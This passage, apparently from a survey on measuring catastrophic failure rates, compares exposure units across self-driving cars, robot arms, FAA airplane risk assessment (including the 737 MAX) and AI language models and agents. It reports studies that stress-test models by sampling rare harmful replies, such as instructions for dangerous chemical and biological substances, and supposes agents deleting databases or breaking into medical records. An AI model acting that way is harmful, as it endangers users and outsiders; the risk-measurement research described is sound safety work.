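| 1 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 360,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the supplier of a 100 Hz controller copied the per-decision failure limit set for a 10 Hz controller, the 100 Hz controller could meet its specification and still cause ten times as many deaths per hour as the limit was meant to allow.

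Counting decisions doesn't make the target easier to verify by driving. A car with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without a failure, so 95% confidence requires about three billion failure-free hours. That is about 10¹⁴ decisions at 10 Hz and about 10¹⁵ at 100 Hz, but the higher count adds no evidence, because decisions a fraction of a second apart respond to almost the same situation.

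### From hours to perception errors at Mobileye

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relate the hourly target to perception errors through redundancy and do not calculate a permitted error rate per camera frame. They distinguish two dangerous errors: a *miss*, where the car mistakes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a *ghost*, where it makes the opposite mistake and may brake hard in front of another vehicle.

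Their design has three perception systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car goes with the majority, so it makes an error only if at least two systems make the same kind of error together. Suppose each system has a probability of at most p of a miss and at most p of a ghost. If the systems were independent, any given pair would miss together with a probability of at most p². The paper allows for some dependence by multiplying this by a factor c. With three possible pairs and two kinds of error,

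probability of a dangerous error ≤ 6cp².

If c is 1, a limit of 10⁻⁹ allows each system a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 77,000 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ examples are enough to test each system, instead of 10⁹.

The paper's introduction describes this as 10⁵ *hours* of driving, but the derivation refers only to "examples" and doesn't specify how long an example lasts. The length matters because the formula squares p. The table applies the formula, with c = 1, to the same hourly target.

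| Length of one example | Permitted p per example | Driving that contains 1/p examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 hours |
| 1 second | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,300 hours |
| 0.1 seconds | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 400 hours |

The choice of unit changes the amount of test driving needed by a factor of 190. An hour is too cautious because it treats a camera error at noon and a radar error at 12:30 as simultaneous, though errors that far apart can't outvote the third system. A single frame is too generous because it counts an error that lasts 20 frames as 20 pieces of evidence instead of one. A reasonable unit is about as long as a typical error lasts.

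The factor c is a bigger difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give plausible reasons why it should be small. For instance, fog may make a camera miss an object but make lidar report one that isn't there, and these are different kinds of error. But to measure c directly, engineers would have to observe two systems failing together, which is supposed to be as rare as the accidents.

Later work has focused on which perception errors matter. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which builds on Mobileye's safety rules, proposes ignoring any error that would not change what those rules require the car to do. For example, failing to detect an object 50 metres off the side of the road would not count as an error.

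*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of an accident over a period of driving, such as 1,000 hours. In its model, an accident can start only when a hazard requires the car to brake. The car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. Some overlooked hazards disappear, for example when the car in front speeds up again. Some accidents happen even though the car detected the hazard.

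This model includes how long an error lasts. On a fast road away from intersections, an overlooked hazard leads to an accident or a late detection after 0.8 seconds on average. At 10 Hz, that is eight wrong decisions in a row, so a per-decision rate would count eight failures for what a driver would see as one.

### Most decisions carry no danger

A car alone on a straight road makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and hardly any of them could hurt anyone. Even in traffic, a single decision often makes little difference. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the software misses a slower car 100 metres ahead in one frame but detects it in the next, and the passengers don't notice.

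The failure rate per decision is therefore the product of two numbers:

failures per decision = share of decisions that are dangerous × chance of mishandling a dangerous one.

The robot taxi's rate of 10⁻¹⁰ could arise if one decision in 10,000 is dangerous and the taxi mishandles one in a million of those. If it moves to a district where dangerous decisions are ten times as common, its rate rises to 10⁻⁹ even though it drives just as well. A developer could also lower the rate by adding thousands of hours of driving on empty roads.

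One response is to divide the number of failures by the number of dangerous situations only. For example, engineers measure a rarely used safety valve's failures per demand, and Talele and Byl's results for a walking robot suggested counting falls per push. The general term for such a situation is a *triggering event*, an event that calls for a safe response.

### Violations per triggering event in SafeManip

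Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, counted failures per triggering event and per episode for the same simulated robot arms. They tested five control policies on 50 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 collection, and those five plus two more on 40 simpler tabletop tasks from the LIBERO collection, with 50 episodes per task.

A program checked the simulation against safety rules 20 times a second. One rule requires the robot to hold a grasped object steadily until releasing it. Another forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching clean items until it has been sanitised. A triggering event occurs when a rule comes into force, such as when a grasp begins. The robot then either follows the rule or violates it. None of these violations is a catastrophe in itself, though some could injure someone in a real kitchen.

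Huang and colleagues counted violations and measured the time robots spent in violation. They call the second measure "unsafe-state exposure", but it measures harm rather than opportunity. The table shows how both measures changed from the simplest kitchen tasks to the longest.

| Measure | Per triggering event | Per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Rose from about 0.03 to 0.075 | Share of episodes with any violation rose from 12% to 60% |
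| Unsafe time, as a share of the episode | Fell | Did not fall |

The two results for unsafe time differ because longer tasks contain more triggering events. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its time in violation during a short task with 5 events, and 2% during a long task with 20 events. The long task then has twice the unsafe time per episode but only half as much per event (0.1% compared with 0.2%). Someone who wants to know whether the robot is safe to have in the kitchen needs the figure per episode.

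Counting violations per triggering event is better for finding out why a robot has improved. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training one of the policies. The share of tasks it completed rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, and violations and triggering events both fell by 26%. Violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, so the better-trained robot got into fewer risky situations but handled each one no more safely.

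A policy's own actions partly determine how many triggering events it meets, so a failure rate per triggering event doesn't measure how well it avoids danger. Suppose one car meets 100 hazards an hour and mishandles one in a million, while another keeps its distance, meets 10 an hour and mishandles one in 200,000. The second car fails five times as often per hazard but has half as many accidents per hour. In SafeManip, failed episodes contained more triggering events than successful ones in tasks of similar complexity, because robots dropped things, tried again and bumped into objects.

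A rate per triggering event can exceed 1, so it is not always a probability. After touching raw food, a robot can touch several clean objects, each counting as a violation, and the policies averaged between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per event. Ranking the policies by violations per event gave the same order as ranking them by the share of episodes with a violation.

### Multiplying an average rate by the number of queries

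Language models answer far more queries in use than developers can test beforehand. The simplest forecast of the number of failures is the expected count, which is the number of queries times the average failure rate per query. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) recommends this as a first approximation.

Broadwater sent 90 safety-related prompts to several models 100 times each. The table gives the resulting forecasts for two of the models, per 100,000 queries.

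| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful output, or no refusal where one was due | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Any of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Depending on the definition of failure, Gemma has 4, 11 or 2.5 times as many failures as GPT-OSS. The forecasts also apply only to 100,000 queries like those in the test, which all concerned safety or security. Multiplying these rates by a chatbot's total traffic would greatly overstate the number of failures if most users ask about recipes and homework.

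*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) gives error counts per million queries for 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The queries are factual questions, many designed to elicit invented answers. Other language models graded each answer's errors from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means the answer rests on a false central claim, such as citing the wrong law, and a grade of 4 means much of the answer is invented.

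The number of errors graded 3 or higher ranges from about 3,000 to 63,000 per million queries. A higher overall error rate does not necessarily mean a higher rate of severe errors. Gemma-2-27B made at least one error in 67% of answers and Gemma-3-4B in 39%, but Gemma-3-4B made nine times as many severe errors.

The published counts do not support Wang's claim that models with matching error rates differ by an order of magnitude in severe errors. Among models whose error rates are within five percentage points of each other, the largest gap in severe errors is about 3.5-fold. Wang's main example of two models with the same error rate but different severity is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. They differ in a fitted measure of how quickly errors become rarer with severity, but have 4,261 and 4,260 severe errors per million.

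Rates per million also make the sample look larger than it is. Each model answered about 4,000 queries, so 3,000 per million represents 12 answers, and the grade 4 rate of about 250 per million for several models represents one. The true counts may be much lower, because the graders were too harsh. In a check of 100 answers, they rated about five times as many severe as a human expert did.

### Modelling the riskiest queries

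Multiplying the average failure rate per query by the number of queries gives the right expected number of failures if the average is right, but a small test can miss the queries that contribute most to that average. Suppose a model will answer a million queries. In one case, every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic reply. In another, ten queries have a 10% chance each and the rest have none. In both cases, the average rate is 10⁻⁶ and the expected count is one.

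In the second case, a random test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten. The developer would almost certainly measure an average of zero, multiply it by a million and expect no failures. A developer who finds the ten queries can block them, whereas in the first case there is no specific query to block. An attacker who finds one of the ten first has a 65% chance of succeeding by repeating it ten times.

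Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast this kind of risk from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Their method looks for near misses:

1. They draw a test set, for instance 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query they estimate the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request nearly every time and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. They calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a particular harmful reply, or sample many replies and count.
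3. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
4. They plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that for many distributions this plot is nearly a straight line at the high end. They fit a line to the ten highest scores.
5. They extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability. This is their forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

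On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in the test the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent changes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds, and the forecast multiplies the exponent by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | p of the riskiest query | Basis |
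|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0.065 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment by drawing n values of p, using the test results for ordinary queries and the extended line for the riskiest ones. The chance is one minus the product of the n values of (1 − p), and it can be high even if no single query is very risky.

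They tested the method using Claude models from 2024 and 100,000 computer-written queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

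Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test with complete replies, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

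The method has not been tested at the scale of real use. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, but attackers who learn from their failures will change their queries. If a few queries are dangerous for a reason that no tested query shares, the test will contain no near misses to extrapolate from.

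### Estimating the risk of a single query

The forecast needs accurate probabilities for the riskiest test queries, and sampling enough replies to get them takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that testing one reply per request can miss many harmful requests that a model sometimes complies with. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it complied at least once with 74% of the requests when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

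To estimate such probabilities with less sampling, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal signals to make harmful replies common, then correct for the alteration. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the original model's risk is 0.5 ÷ 5,000 = 10⁻⁴. This technique, called *importance sampling*, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's parameters.

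Their results also show how much risk varies between queries. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.0015 with the riskiest rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the question's risk by a factor of 300 million.

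Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The split was also random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups.

### Tokens, tool calls, queries and tasks

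A query is a clear enough unit for a chatbot, but there are several possible units for an AI agent that works on a task by itself. The agent calls the model many times, and each call produces a string of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Some calls lead to *tool calls*, instructions that make other software do something, such as run a command or send an email.

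Suppose that in one task out of 10,000, such an agent causes a catastrophe, for example by deleting a customer database. Each task takes 30 tool calls and 40 model queries of 500 tokens each.

| Unit | Number per task | Catastrophes per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Query | 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tool call | 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Task | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |

The token is the closest technical match to a step, because the model generates one token at a time, but it is the worst unit for a safety target. A single token is rarely harmful by itself, and a model that uses twice as many tokens to do the same work, without failing less often, halves its failure rate per token. Token probabilities are better used to calculate the risk of a whole reply, as Jones and colleagues do.

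Queries work well as a unit when a single reply contains the harm, such as instructions for making a poison. They work less well for agents, because several replies that each look harmless can add up to a harmful plan. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to whole conversations, which would require simulating how a user responds at each turn.

An agent affects things outside the conversation through tool calls, so they are the nearest equivalent of a robot's movements. Most are harmless, but they range from reading a file to erasing a disk. Counting only calls that delete, send, pay or otherwise do something hard to undo would be more informative, and those calls would be a kind of triggering event. Even then, an agent that deletes ten files in ten calls would have a lower rate than one that deletes them in one call.

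A task is what the customer pays for, but tasks vary in size even more than training episodes do. An operator could report the failure rate per irreversible tool call together with the number of such calls per task. If three of a task's 30 calls are irreversible and all the catastrophes come from those three, an agent that fails on one in 30,000 irreversible calls fails on one in 10,000 tasks. The rate per call measures how reliably the agent handles dangerous actions and the number of calls per task measures how often it takes them, so the operator can tell which of the two to reduce.

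## Total catastrophes across a fleet and its lifetime

The number of catastrophes to prepare for depends as much on the amount of use as on the failure rate. For the hypothetical robot taxi, one failure in ten billion decisions meant 131 deaths a year with 10,000 taxis on the road. The argument for counting the total is that it measures the harm to society.

The FAA uses a total of this kind when it certifies airplanes. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means engineers do not expect it to happen during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The other grades of likelihood also refer to lifetimes. The table compares the wording with the hourly limits for an imaginary type with 5,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, or 3 × 10⁸ hours in all.

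| Grade | When the FAA expects the condition | Probability per flight hour | Expected events per airplane | Expected events in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | At least once in each airplane's life | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 0.6 to 60 | 3,000 to 300,000 |
| Remote | Several times among a number of airplanes | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.006 to 0.6 | 30 to 3,000 |
| Extremely remote | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.00006 to 0.006 | 0.3 to 30 |
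| Extremely improbable | Never in the life of the whole fleet | 10⁻⁹ or less | 0.00006 or less | 0.3 or less |

For a single failure condition, the limit fits the description "not anticipated" fairly well, since an expected count of 0.3 means a 26% chance that the condition ever happens. If the FAA accepts three times the limit, as it may, the chance rises to 59% and the description is hard to justify.

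The agreement does not hold for the airplane as a whole. British regulators assumed 100 catastrophic conditions. In the worst case, all of them are exactly at 10⁻⁹, and the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet is 30. About 26 of the 100 conditions would happen at least once.

The total also depends on how many airplanes are sold. A type with 200 such airplanes would have an expected 1.2 catastrophes under the same assumptions. The fleet of 5,000 would need an hourly limit of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per condition to match that total. A regulator has a practical reason to prefer an hourly limit, since nobody knows at certification how many airplanes the manufacturer will sell.

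The expected number of catastrophes also depends on which airplanes are counted as the fleet. The FAA intended that an extremely improbable condition should not occur on any transport airplane the rule covers. But it approves one design at a time, so in practice it asks each manufacturer to show this only for the airplanes in its own application. If ten types each had 5,000 airplanes and an expected count of 0.3 for the same kind of failure, the expected total across all ten would be three.

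### Fleet risk and individual risk

Once airplanes are in service, the FAA can calculate the total directly, because it knows roughly how many there are and how much they fly. Its engineers do this when someone reports a defect, using the method in the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*. The version described here is a draft that would replace one from 2011. According to the accompanying policy statement, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, before TARAM the agency had formal guidance of this kind only for engines and auxiliary power units. For other defects it relied on engineering judgment and, loosely, on the certification guidance.

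TARAM produces two main figures:

fleet risk = failures per flight hour × flight hours left in the fleet × chance that a failure causes an accident × share of the people aboard who die

individual risk = failures per flight hour × chance that a failure causes an accident × share of the people aboard who die.

Fleet risk is the expected number of "weighted events", in which each accident is weighted by the share of people aboard who die, as in Barnett's death risk per flight. Multiplying by the number of people aboard turns weighted events into deaths. Individual risk is a rate per flight hour because it leaves out the remaining hours. For parts that wear out, engineers add up each airplane's chance of developing the defect before it retires, then multiply the total by the chance that nobody finds the defect in time.

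In the handbook's worked example, a fictional small airliner has a faulty control unit in its entertainment system. A capacitor in the unit can short-circuit and start a fire.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Short circuits so far | 9 in 8.64 million flight hours, or 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Flight hours left | 335 airplanes × 2.1 hours a day × 12,053 days = 8.5 million |
| A short circuit burns through the unit's case | 1 in 9 |
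| A burn-through causes a fire the crew can't control | 1 in 20 |
| Such a fire causes a crash | 9 in 10 |
| Share of the people aboard who die in a crash | 68% |

The expected totals for the fleet are 8.8 more short circuits, 0.044 crashes and 0.030 weighted events. The last figure exceeds the FAA's fleet-risk guideline of 0.02 weighted events, so the engineers treat the capacitor as a safety issue. The individual risk is 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is 3.5% of the guideline of 10⁻⁷. The capacitor poses very little risk to any one passenger, and an agency that looked only at individual risk would take no action.

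The reverse can happen in a small fleet. Suppose five old airplanes have 2,000 flight hours left each and a defect that kills everyone aboard at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The fleet risk is 0.01, half the guideline, but the individual risk is ten times its guideline. The fleet risk is low only because so few people will fly on these airplanes, and those who do still face the higher individual risk. The two guidelines are equally strict for a fleet with 200,000 hours left (0.02 ÷ 10⁻⁷). Fleets with more hours left reach the limit on fleet risk first, and those with fewer reach the limit on individual risk first.

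The FAA adds up fleet risk across groups of airplanes, but for individual risk it uses the figure for the worst group instead of an average. It may also calculate individual risk for especially dangerous flights, such as those that depart with a backup system out of order, if it expects at least ten of them. This minimum keeps engineers from basing the figure on a coincidence that will probably never occur.

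The FAA also uses individual risk to decide how urgent a repair is. Above 10⁻⁶ per hour it considers urgent action, and above 10⁻⁵ it says an airplane should not carry commercial passengers for any length of time. A limit on total fleet risk would be too weak for this purpose, because even a very dangerous airplane adds little to the total in a week.

For large airplanes, the FAA's fleet guideline is three expected deaths. Below 150 people aboard, the FAA instead uses 0.02 weighted events, which equals three deaths at 150 people (0.02 × 150 = 3). The airliner in the example carries 78 people, so its 0.030 weighted events amount to 2.3 expected deaths. It exceeds the weighted-event guideline but would have passed a test based on deaths, because it carries fewer people.

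For a large fleet, the guideline is much stricter than the certification limit. In the imaginary fleet with 3 × 10⁸ hours, the guideline of 0.02 weighted events equals 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour if every accident kills everyone aboard. A condition exactly at the certification limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be 15 times the guideline. The FAA tells its engineers not to use TARAM to re-examine past certifications, so the two standards need not be compared in practice, but a manufacturer could meet the certification limit and still be far from meeting the guideline.

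### The Boeing 737 MAX analysis of 2018

In late 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a malfunction in its flight control system. About a month later, the FAA used TARAM to estimate what would happen if nobody fixed the problem. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, reports an estimate of 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's 30 to 40 years of service. That is one crash every two or three years, and the total number of crashes is about 770 times the guideline of 0.02.

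The same forecast looks much milder as an hourly rate. If the MAX fleet flew 3 × 10⁸ hours, like the imaginary fleet, 15.4 crashes would mean one every 19 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Even if every crash killed everyone aboard, that rate would be about half the individual-risk guideline in the draft handbook.

The FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, with instructions for pilots on handling a repeat of the malfunction. The agency let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix that everyone expected to be quick. The second crash, in Ethiopia, came just over four months after the first.

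A lifetime total was a good basis for deciding that the airplane needed a fix, but whether to ground it in the meantime depended on how many crashes to expect before the fix arrived. At the forecast's average pace, six months of flying would bring about 0.2 crashes. The right figure was lower because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet. But even a tenth of 0.2, or 0.02, would be three times the guideline the FAA's draft now gives for the repair period, which is 0.0067 weighted events when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident.

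The figure of 15.4 was also far less precise than it looks. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". For an analysis other than the MAX one, he needed the probability that pilots would respond wrongly to a failure. The FAA pilots he asked gave hugely varying answers, and he settled on 1 in 100. TARAM multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold.

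Such an error would not have changed the conclusion that the MAX needed a fix, since 1.5 crashes is still 77 times the guideline, but it could easily have changed a decision about the following six months, because the estimate for that period was much closer to the limit.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA mostly filled gaps in its data with engineering judgment. It also found that the FAA did not connect its analyses to the fault trees that manufacturers make for certification, which are diagrams of the combinations of part failures that can make a system fail. Connecting the two could reveal missing failure conditions and supply some of the missing probabilities.

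The review also criticised how TARAM treats failures that depend on each other. If one failure makes another more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a risk. FAA engineers try to avoid this by estimating directly how often a defect leads to an accident, but they rarely have enough data on combinations of failures to do it well. TARAM doesn't quantify common-cause failures at all. As a safeguard, the FAA's review board can declare a condition unsafe if a common cause could foreseeably produce a catastrophe, whatever risk TARAM calculates.

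The National Academies also found that TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics perform their safety tasks. For a malfunction that pilots had to recognise and correct within moments, as on the MAX, their reliability may be the most important number in the calculation. The committee recommended looking at the methods of the US nuclear regulator, which breaks a human task into steps and adjusts the chance of error at each step for training, fatigue and stress.

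The committee could not say which of these weaknesses affected the MAX analysis, because FAA managers declined to discuss it. According to The Columbian, the committee also found that the agency had only one recognised expert in TARAM and no regular training in it.

The FAA's draft handbook is undated, but its policy statement cites the certification circular of August 2024. The handbook addresses part of the criticism. The National Academies had asked for an account of the uncertainty in each input, and the FAA now recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values, particularly for human reliability. The FAA also describes its guidelines as non-binding advice, whereas The Columbian wrote that a result above 0.02 requires at least an airworthiness directive.

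In the draft's example, the fleet risk depends heavily on a single judgment about how often a burn-through causes an uncontrollable fire. The text uses one in 20, which gives a fleet risk of 0.03, while the worksheet for the same airplane uses one in four, which would raise the risk to 0.15.

### Exposure from AI agents

AI agents could accumulate hours far faster than airplanes do. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of Epoch AI research, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on hardware built with the memory chips projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent. With today's most capable models, these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Assuming a 40-hour work week, that equals about 33 million to 167 million agents running day and night.

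In nine hours, even 33 million agents would log 3 × 10⁸ hours, the lifetime total of the imaginary fleet of 5,000 airplanes. At 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per agent-hour, they would cause about 290 catastrophes a year, and 167 million agents would cause about 1,500. For 33 million agents to cause no more than one a century on average, the rate could be no higher than about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per hour. A rate that seems extremely safe for an airliner may therefore be unacceptable for agents if their catastrophes are even roughly as bad as a plane crash.

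Exposure is also growing. Each time it doubles, the catastrophe rate has to halve to keep the expected number of catastrophes constant, whether or not copies of an agent tend to fail together. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) uses chip sales and an index of chip performance to estimate growth in the world's capacity to run agents. Raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same year, so each unit could support about 1.8 times as much work by agents.

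If use grew as fast as capacity, agents' catastrophe rate per hour would have to fall by a factor of 4.6 (78%) every year to keep the annual number of catastrophes from rising. The table continues that growth for three years to illustrate the arithmetic, with the first year's values set to 1.

| Years later | Exposure | Rate that keeps the count level | Expected count if the rate only halves each year |
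|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.047 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.010 | 12 |

A developer who halved the failure rate every year would still have 12 times as many catastrophes after three years. The failure-free testing needed to show that the rate is low enough to keep the number of catastrophes constant would also grow 4.6-fold every year.

However, capacity is only a proxy for use. Chips can wait in warehouses for a data centre, sit idle at night, or train new models. Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up with the hardware, leaving "a glut of AI agents". But demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. If so, operators would leave less hardware idle, and use could grow faster than capacity until all the hardware was in use.

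Use can grow faster than capacity at a single company. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by what it would cost at public prices. If that cost tracks exposure, the failure rate would have to halve roughly every month to keep the company's expected number of failures constant. The cost is an imperfect measure because it also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

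A limit on total catastrophes also needs a definition of the fleet. Developers replace their models often, so a lifetime limit for each model would reset at every release. With a limit for each company, two companies with half the market each would be allowed twice as many catastrophes in total as one company with all of it. Regulators could avoid both problems with a yearly limit covering all agents of a given kind, though they would then have to divide it among the companies.

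### When a constant rate is good enough

An agent's developer might object that a limit on total failures penalizes agents for being widely used. If twice as many people use an agent, it causes twice as many failures but also does twice as much good, and each user runs the same risk as before. On this view, each use should be judged by whether it is worth its own risk, regardless of how many other people make the same choice. Airlines carry far more passengers than they did 50 years ago, and few travellers would want fewer flights just to reduce the worldwide number of crashes.

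The argument is sound for harms that fall on the people who benefit, if they know the risk and can recover or be compensated. Suppose an agent ruins a user's spreadsheet once in 10,000 tasks. A user who gives it 100 tasks a year has a 1% chance of losing a spreadsheet, whether the agent has a thousand users or a billion. An insurer could cover the losses by charging a premium per task, and total premiums would grow in proportion to claims. Requiring the failure rate to fall 4.6-fold a year would deprive people of a useful service to prevent losses they would gladly accept.

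A failure rate per agent does not by itself measure the risk to outsiders, which depends on the total across all agents. For example, a hospital patient is exposed to every agent on the internet that might break into her records, including those that other people run for their own profit. If the number of agents rises tenfold and the rate per agent stays constant, her risk also rises tenfold, even if she never uses an agent.

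A fixed limit on the rate per hour also fails for catastrophes that society could not recover from. Suppose the expected number of such catastrophes in the first year is 0.001. If exposure and the rate stay constant, the chance of at least one within five years is 0.5%. If exposure grows 4.6-fold every year at the same rate, the chance is 44%. Every user shares that risk, so one person's risk depends on how much others use the agent. The benefits of extra use cannot be set against the harm in the usual way, because the catastrophe would end them too. A developer therefore has to limit the total risk over the whole period of use and derive the permitted rate per hour from how many hours the agents will run.

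## Does the failure rate stay constant as exposure grows?

A developer can collect a million hours of evidence about an agent in about six weeks by running 1,000 copies for 1,000 hours each and adding up the hours, as Waymo does with its cars' miles. Running one copy for a million hours would take 114 years. The two approaches give the same expected number of failures only if the failure rate stays constant as a copy keeps running.

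The table compares three imaginary agents. Each copy carries on after a failure, and its failure rate depends only on how long it has been running.

| How the failure rate changes | Expected failures, 1,000 copies for 1,000 hours | Expected failures, one copy for a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Early faults: a 0.1% chance of failure in the first hour, none later | 1 | 0.001 |
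| Wear: rises in proportion to running time, reaching 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour after 1,000 hours | 1 | 1,000 |

All three agents average one failure in the pooled test. If a developer assumed a constant rate, their estimate of a long-running copy's failures would be a thousand times too high for the agent with early faults and a thousand times too low for the agent that wears out.

Drift is another reason that running many copies briefly is not equivalent to running one copy for a long time. New software, new users and new kinds of attack appear over time, regardless of how long any copy has been running. A thousand copies tested in the same six weeks all run under the conditions of those weeks, so their million hours don't measure the failure rate under next year's conditions.

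Pooling exposure across copies does not require a constant hazard if the copies in use will run for the same lengths of time, and in the same conditions, as the copies tested. It can mislead when a developer tests short runs and sells long ones. Aircraft engineers handle this problem by replacing parts before they wear out, but an AI agent has no such parts, and its parameters usually stay fixed during a run. Its hazard may still rise, because its record of the work so far keeps growing and an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. The hazard may instead fall if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. Most of the debate over whether it rises or falls has relied on one dataset.

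### Ord's half-life

METR, a research nonprofit, times software engineers on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each agent's success rate and reports the *50% time horizon*, the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the agent succeeds on half its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version with 228 tasks. About four engineers attempted a typical task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

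The exposure unit here is a minute of human work, not a minute of the agent's running time. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. A task that takes a person two hours might take an agent five minutes or five hours, and the horizon would be the same.

Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that each agent has a constant hazard per minute that the task would take a human. The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a series of smaller ones, where failing any of them fails the whole task.

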